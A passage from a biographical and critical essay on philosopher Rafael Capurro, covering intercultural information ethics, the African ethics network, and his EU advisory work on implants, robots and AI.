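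Privacy soon dominated the field, perhaps too much. In *Intercultural information ethics*, a journal overview, Capurro (2008) complained that the debate was narrow and left out non-digital media and earlier periods.

### Does this lead to relativism?

One of the sharpest critics was Karsten Weber, a German philosopher who had helped to run the ICIE since 2005. In *Information Ethics in a Different Voice*, published in the centre's own journal, Weber (2010) argues that most of the work in the field only describes what people believe. He calls the paper by Nakada and Tamura excellent, but classes it as social psychology. The fact that members of a culture handle privacy in a certain way can't show that they are right to do so.

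Weber gives the example of someone who says that a certain culture can't justify individual privacy because its members value the community more. Without the facts about the culture, this is the claim that the common good is more important than individual rights. That claim needs an argument, and facts about the culture don't provide one. Weber wants philosophers to start from general theories such as utilitarianism or liberalism and apply them to information technology, as earlier thinkers derived rules of war from more abstract principles. He adds in a footnote that working upwards from local moralities always risks ending in relativism.

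Capurro had answered most of Weber's criticism before Weber wrote. He insisted on the same distinction between morality and ethics, so Weber's complaint applies more to how people practised the field than to how Capurro defined it. On relativism, Capurro (2008), in the handbook chapter *Intercultural Information Ethics*, calls his position neither subjectivist, nor objectivist, nor simply relativistic. He argues that moral claims have a common ground in experiences that all people share. Everyone finds themselves in a world they didn't choose, knows that they will die, and has to take care of their life together with others. Cultures interpret these experiences differently, but they can discuss their interpretations because the experiences are the same.

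He contrasts this with the approach of Charles Ess, who looks for shared norms that each culture may apply in its own way. Capurro asks where these norms come from, and he doubts that one norm can unite irreducible positions.

This explains why a dialogue between cultures is possible, but it doesn't settle disputes. If a German and a Japanese editor disagree about whether to print the name of a murderer's school, neither can derive an answer from knowing that they are mortal. Capurro would probably accept this, because he says that people don't have to arrive at identical norms. Weber would reply that the editors still need a reason to prefer one answer, and he seems to be right. But his own method has trouble too. Utilitarians and liberals also disagree about privacy, and Weber admits that the search for principles everyone can accept will most likely fail.

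Capurro ran into the problem in practice when Tehran University invited him to speak in 2014. He offered a lecture he had just given in Turkey, "Shapes of Freedom in the Digital Age". His hosts agreed but asked for a different title because people could misunderstand the word "freedom", so he called the talk "Shapes of Human Interplay in the Digital Age". He had made freedom the basis of information ethics in 1985, and by freedom he always meant people's openness to one another, so "human interplay" isn't a bad translation. Refusing to change the title would have meant giving no talk, though a critic could still see the change as giving in to censorship.

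On the same trip, a student in Shiraz asked him whether some cultures might be fundamentally incompatible. Capurro answered that language gives people a common basis for understanding each other, but that translation never ends.

### The journal and the African network

Capurro founded the *International Review of Information Ethics* (IRIE) in 2004 with Felix Weil, a friend who ran a company in Stuttgart, and was its editor-in-chief until 2018. It was free to read. The first issues were titled *International Journal of Information Ethics* and had Hausmanninger as the third editor. Guest editors put together most of the later issues, each on a single topic. The topics changed as technology did, from search engines in 2005 and electronic waste in 2009 to cyberwarfare in 2013 and networked toys in 2018.

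The work in Africa began in 2005, when Capurro and the South African information scientist Johannes Britz had coffee at the railway station after a conference in the Dutch city of Enschede. They talked about how little interest there was in information ethics in and from Africa, and Britz promised to try to organise a conference. He won the support of Coetzee Bester of the University of Pretoria, who had been a member of parliament under Nelson Mandela. This account is Capurro's own, but an ICIE list of past events confirms that the conference took place in Pretoria from 5 to 7 February 2007. The University of Pretoria, the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and the ICIE organised it, and the South African government sponsored it under the patronage of UNESCO.

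The participants discussed the protection of indigenous knowledge, the flow of information between North and South, and the loss of African experts to richer countries. In his keynote, Capurro explored *ubuntu*, which the philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes as central to social and political thought among Bantu-speaking peoples. It includes sharing and caring for one another, and a related saying can be translated as "people are other people through other people". Capurro asked what this implies for privacy. If people become persons through their community, a right to keep information from that community may need a different justification from the German one. He left this question to African scholars.

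The conference produced the Tshwane Declaration on Information Ethics in Africa, named after the municipality that includes Pretoria, and the Africa Network for Information Ethics (ANIE). A workshop on electronic government followed in Pretoria in 2009, and further conferences took place in Gaborone in 2010, Pretoria in 2012 and Kampala in 2014. The University of Pretoria also set up an African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics. This is good evidence that the network lasted and that Africans largely ran it. It is hard to tell from conferences and books, though, whether governments or companies in Africa treat information differently as a result.

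### After retirement

Capurro's visiting posts mostly came out of these partnerships. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, where Britz became provost, made him a fellow in information ethics in 2007/08, and according to Capurro he held further positions there until 2012. He was a distinguished researcher in Pretoria from 2012 and a research associate there from 2020 to 2022. His CV gives several dates for a senior fellowship at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, where Nakada taught. The university's letter of appointment, which he reproduces, gives the term as April 2015 to March 2017. In Stuttgart, he has been on the advisory board of the HdM's Institute for Digital Ethics since 2014.

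He also founded the Capurro Fiek Foundation, named after himself and his wife, Annette Fiek. The foundation and the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee gave ANIE's first award to Bester, and the foundation co-organised a conference on information law and ethics in Pretoria in 2016. ANIE gave Capurro an award in 2014. These honours show that the members valued one another's work, but most came from a small circle of friends, so they are weak evidence of his standing outside it.

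Sources disagree about when Capurro stopped leading the ICIE. Steiner Verlag's profile says 2008. The centre's archive on his website covers the years up to 2018, and the University of Alberta's *International Center for Information Ethics* states that Jared Bielby, a Canadian who had co-edited the volume in Capurro's honour, took over that year with a new advisory board.

The later date has better support. A list of goals that the ICIE drew up for 2018 describes the new board's plans, including a yearly review of how to define the field. Capurro also continued to act for the centre after 2008. He organised a conference with Renmin University in Beijing in 2010, and the certificate he received in Shiraz in 2014 is addressed to him at the ICIE. He may have given up some formal role in 2008, but none of these accounts names a successor in that year.

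Capurro writes in his memoir that the centre and the journal were transferred to the University of Alberta in 2020. Most likely Bielby became head in 2018 and the university became the official host afterwards. For a time Bielby shared the work with Rachel Fischer from South Africa.

In 2023 the ICIE moved again, to the Brazilian Institute of Information in Science and Technology (IBICT), under Marco Schneider. Capurro had worked with researchers there for years and belongs to one of the institute's research groups. Arthur Bezerra of IBICT is now president, and Schneider and Bielby are the executive directors. The vice president, Maximiliano Rodríguez-Fleitas, teaches information ethics in Montevideo. Most of the advisers work in Latin America. The centre lists Capurro as founder and names no other officer or adviser in Germany.

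## Advice on implants, robots and artificial intelligence

While he was building his networks, Capurro also advised the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, as a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE). The Commission set up the EGE in December 1997. An earlier panel had dealt with biotechnology, and the new group covered all of science and technology. Its members, mostly professors of subjects such as law, medicine, biology, philosophy and theology, advise the Commission on moral questions that come up as it prepares policies and laws.

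### Membership and influence

The Commission appoints the members as individuals, so they don't speak for a country or an employer. When Capurro joined, the Commission's president still chose them informally, according to *A revitalised European Group on Ethics and new technologies eyes the future* (CORDIS, 2001), an interview with Noëlle Lenoir, then head of the group. The *Commission Decision of 11 May 2005 on the renewal of the mandate* introduced an open call for applications and raised the maximum number of members from 12 to 15. Under the current rules, a committee of three also helps select members, who serve unpaid for up to three years at a time.

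The group's opinions are not binding, and Lenoir said that the group "doesn't have power as such". But it can take up a subject without waiting for the Commission to ask, and it publishes every opinion along with any dissent. Capurro defends this arrangement in *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (2004). He thinks that an ethics council should reflect rather than decide, that it doesn't need consensus, and that its job is not to make public policy "more moral". He also describes the members sitting down in the canteen at the same table as Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, who didn't know who they were. When they told him that they were his advisers and didn't bite, Prodi barked at them.

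Capurro's CV gives his membership as 2000 to 2010, but the official dates cover a shorter period. The European Commission (2001) announced the twelve appointments on 24 April 2001. Capurro's 2004 article gives the date as 2 April, which may be a misprint. The CV's starting year of 2000 probably comes from counting the new mandate from the end of the old one. His first term ended in March 2005, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 October 2005 on the appointment of the members* (2005) gave him a second. About 38 people had applied. Nine members of the old group wanted to continue, and the Commission kept six, including Capurro. The decision appointed him for four years, although he gives five in his memoir, so his term should have ended in October 2009. He may have stayed on until a new group took over.

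A speaker biography for the Pirate Security Conference 2026 adds "new mandate 2016-" to the dates of Capurro's EGE membership. This almost certainly refers to the group's mandate rather than his own membership. Capurro's website states that the EGE finished its activities in 2015, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156 of 9 February 2021 renewing the mandate* (2021) confirms that the Commission renewed the group's mandate in May 2016. The Commission didn't appoint the new members until March 2017, according to the VPH Institute's *Commission appoints new advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies* (2017). Capurro's CV, updated in 2024, still gives 2010 as the end of his membership.

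### Opinion 20 on implants

The group took up implants on its own initiative. It heard experts in 2003 and 2004 and held a round table in Amsterdam. Capurro was one of the two rapporteurs, the members who take the lead on an opinion. The other was Stefano Rodotà, a law professor from Rome who chaired the Italian data protection authority. All twelve members put their names to the opinion, *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body*, which they adopted on 16 March 2005. The whole group was responsible for the text, but its warning against treating the body as data, at the expense of language and imagination, sounds like Capurro, and its many references to data protection law probably came from Rodotà.

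The group considered information and communication technology (ICT) implants already on the market, such as pacemakers, cochlear implants for deaf people, insulin pumps and electrodes that control the tremor of Parkinson's disease. It also looked at identification chips and devices still in research, including an artificial hippocampus to restore memory. Some devices were little more than ideas, such as a telephone in a tooth or an artificial eye that sees infrared light. The group distinguished implants that work alone from those that an outside computer can read or control, because a network gives other people access to the body.

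The group's basic principles were human dignity and the integrity of the body. It derived more specific principles from dignity, including privacy, informed consent, fair access and the rule against using a person merely as a means. It took other tests from law. Under data minimisation, nobody should use an implant if a less intrusive tool would do. Under proportionality, even a legitimate purpose must be important enough to justify the means. The precautionary principle calls for continuous assessment, not necessarily a ban, where a serious risk is possible but uncertain.

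On this view, consent is necessary but not sufficient. The group relied on the Omega case of 2004, in which the European Court of Justice let German authorities ban a game called "Playing at Killing" as an affront to human dignity, even though the players had consented.

The group set three conditions for medical implants. The objective must be important, such as saving a life or restoring health, the implant must be necessary to achieve it, and there must be no other method that is less invasive and more cost-effective. A pacemaker clearly meets these conditions. Cochlear implants for deaf children were harder to judge, because the group worried that promoting them imposes a particular idea of "normality" and neglects the signing community, and it asked for further study.

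The group considered non-medical implants a "potential threat to human dignity and democratic society" and treated them more strictly. Whether an implant counts as medical depends more on its purpose than on its construction. An artificial hippocampus is medical if it restores a stroke patient's memory, but an enhancement if it improves a healthy person's memory. The group accepted enhancement only to bring people into the "normal" range, if they wish, or to improve their health prospects, for example by making the immune system resistant to HIV.

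The group conceded that this line is not strict and that "normal" is not precise. It drew the line mainly because it feared a two-class society in which the rich buy better memories. It also compared enhancement to doping in sport, where athletes come under pressure to use whatever their rivals use. These are good reasons to worry about who gets implants and how freely they choose them, but weaker reasons for stopping at "normal", because a memory chip that everybody could afford would not create two classes.

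### The VeriChip

The VeriChip shows how the tests work together. It was a radio tag about the size of a grain of rice, which a doctor placed in the fatty tissue of the upper arm. It had no battery and worked only within a few feet of a scanner, so nobody could track the wearer by satellite. Hospitals could use it to access a patient's medical history, and guests at the Baja Beach Club, which had branches in Spain and the Netherlands, used it to pay for drinks.

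The group started with the chip's risks. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed ten, including tissue reactions, migration through the body and insecure data, but had still allowed medical use. The group was astonished, and suggested that a regulator that took precaution seriously might have refused.

The next step was to ask what the chip was for. In a hospital, it might tell doctors the blood type and allergies of an unconscious patient. That is an important objective, but data minimisation rules out an implant used only to identify patients if a less invasive tool is equally secure. For most people, a bracelet or a card would probably do. The case for a chip is stronger for a patient with dementia who keeps taking the bracelet off, but its use would then have to meet the special rules for people who can't consent.

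The nightclub implant is clearly unacceptable, even if the guest consents, because faster drinks are too trivial a gain to justify putting an object under the skin. The group held that proportionality rules out implants that only make it easier to enter public premises. It added that turning the body into a source of profit conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

A third suggested use was tracking people on parole. The group would require a law, an urgent need in a democratic society, the lack of any less intrusive method, and an independent court to approve and monitor each case. Even then, it did not favour the practice. The VeriChip would be of little help, since it can't show where someone is between scanners.

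One objection is that an adult who wants a chip for the bar harms nobody and should be free to have one. The group replied that dignity also limits what people may do with their own bodies, but the Omega case only partly supports this. That case was about a public business selling simulated killing, while the guest's chip is a private matter. The group also noted that people sometimes appeal to dignity to impose their values on others, and it affirmed a right to have an implant and keep it secret, provided that the implant meets the group's principles. Its conclusion about the nightclub is therefore more convincing as a warning to companies than as a restriction on guests.

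Published criticism from the time concerned the group more than its views on implants. CORDIS's *New members of European group on ethics in science and new technologies* reported in 2005 that two members of the European Parliament, Miroslav Mikolášik and Peter Liese, said the group's membership had been "very unbalanced" and that most members supported almost unlimited freedom of research. They cited the 2002 opinion on stem cell patents as evidence. Capurro's account of that opinion partly answers the criticism, because it records that the group refused patents on creating human embryos by cloning and published one member's dissent. The criticism fits the implants opinion even less well, because the group considered many actual or potential implants legally inadmissible.

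The group recommended that the Commission propose legislation, because no existing law explicitly covered non-medical implants. It wanted medical implants to be regulated like drugs with the same purpose. It also called for bans on implants that change a person's identity or memory or that help some people dominate others. The bans can't apply to every treatment, since the group counted a nerve stimulator for severe depression among the accepted medical devices.

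The group expected to review its advice within three to five years, but none of its next five opinions was a review. Capurro continued to speak on the subject, in July 2005 at the conference in Enschede and in 2010 at a meeting on neuroscience and law in Milan.

In his second term, Capurro was one of four rapporteurs for Opinion 25, on the ethics of synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. The others were Pere Puigdomènech Rosell, a molecular geneticist from Barcelona, Julian Kinderlerer and Paula Martinho da Silva. Capurro later drew on this experience at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where he worked with Armin Grunwald's institute for technology assessment on the ethics of nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

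### Robots and human desires

The Commission also paid for two research projects in which Capurro took part. ETHICBOTS (2005 to 2008), led by Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples, dealt with robots, bionic devices that join machines to the body, and software agents. Capurro wrote case studies of these technologies with Tamburrini and Jutta Weber, and wrote on the ethical regulation of robots in Europe with Weber, Michael Nagenborg and Christoph Pingel. ETICA (2009 to 2011), led by Bernd Carsten Stahl of De Montfort University in England, dealt with information technologies that were still emerging. Capurro contributed mainly to the report on their ethical evaluation.

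His paper "Ethics and Robotics" came out of the discussions in ETHICBOTS and a workshop in Pisa in May 2007. He argues that robots mirror human desires, and the title of the Italian version calls them "masks of human desire". This moves the moral question from the machine to the people who want it. For example, a family might buy the same robot to look after a grandmother because they want her to be safer or because they want to visit her less often. Knowing the family's motive doesn't settle who should pay if the robot drops her, so the work on regulation was also needed.

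Capurro then asked whether people in Japan and the West want different things from robots. He and Makoto Nakada published "An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics" in 2013, and in 2015 Capurro gave a keynote on the subject at a symposium of the University of Tsukuba and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation. In a paper presented in Beijing in 2010, Nakada had already placed robots, like blogs and privacy, within *Seken*, the traditional social world, or *Ba*, roughly a place or a shared situation.

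In another dialogue with Nakada, Capurro describes *Ba* as a place that messages pass through. His example is *The Tale of Genji*, the classic novel of Japanese court life, in which lovers constantly exchange poems and judge one another by their handwriting. Nakada answers that the hero also belongs to *Ikai*, a different world where the fixed rules of *Seken* don't apply.

If people think of robots in this way, they may care less about whether a robot is autonomous and more about how it fits into the relationships around it. But a medieval novel is weak evidence for what a Japanese family expects from a robot today. Weber's complaint about intercultural ethics also applies, because a difference in attitudes wouldn't show which attitude is right.

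### Privacy, cars and algorithms

From 2011 to 2013 Capurro worked on a project on internet privacy for acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. With the philosopher Michael Eldred and Daniel Nagel, he expanded the ethics group's results into the book *Digital Whoness* (2013). In his chapter on intercultural ethics, he describes privacy as the ability to withdraw from the gaze of others and to share one's life with people one has freely chosen. Someone who messages a friend about an illness still has privacy in this sense, but loses it if an insurer reads the message.

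This definition also explains the concern about implants more clearly than dignity alone does. A person can decide whom to tell about an allergy, but a chip that any scanner can read takes away part of that decision. Capurro adds that people enrich their identity through exchange between cultures, and that a culture which excludes others has lost touch with an openness all cultures share.

He advised companies only briefly. He sat on Daimler's advisory board for integrity and corporate responsibility from May 2016 to July 2017, and he also advised the health insurer AOK Nordost on digital transformation in those years. In November 2016 the German car industry's association brought him together with Elmar Degenhart, the head of the car parts maker Continental, to discuss future mobility. In June 2017 he gave an interview on autonomous cars titled "Autonomous Zombies are not an Option". He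 was still on Daimler's advisory board at the time, so he was not a disinterested commentator, though the title does not promote the technology.

He turned to AI more directly in "Enculturating Algorithms" (2019), in the journal *NanoEthics*, and in "The Age of Artificial Intelligences" (2020), in the journal he had founded. He had already taught a seminar on AI in the 1980s, and his 1988 essay "The Responsibility of Thinking" dealt with the moral questions Joseph Weizenbaum had raised about it.

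### The Weizenbaum lecture

Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had fled Nazi Germany with his family as a boy. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists took it seriously, and by the use of computers in the Vietnam War. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which attacked the idea that calculation can replace human judgement.

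Capurro met Weizenbaum at a gathering in Zurich in 1992, and in January 2008 they were both in Davos on a panel about virtual worlds with the founders of Second Life and LinkedIn. In 2021 Capurro received the award named after Weizenbaum and gave his lecture about him.

In *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2021), Capurro calls Weizenbaum a *parrhesiastes*, Greek for someone who speaks a truth that may put them in danger, an idea he took from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. His main evidence is the reaction to Weizenbaum's 1976 book. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum asked in return whether there could be an authentic model of human beings that did not rest on philosophical and moral thinking.

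The description fits Weizenbaum's courage better than his situation. The Greek word suggests a greater danger than harsh criticism. Weizenbaum called himself a heretic and a dissident, and colleagues attacked him harshly, but he was already a full professor at MIT.

Capurro then applies Weizenbaum's criticism to the present. He sees a "metaphysics of 'higher intelligences'" in current talk about AI and calls it "cybergnosis", after the ancient religious movements that promised salvation through secret knowledge. The label may describe some enthusiasts well, but it doesn't show that machines can't surpass people, and they already do at many tasks. His concern about responsibility is better founded, because it doesn't depend on machines being limited. If a hospital lets a program decide which patients to treat first, somebody still has to answer for that decision, even if the program is usually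 better at it than the doctors.
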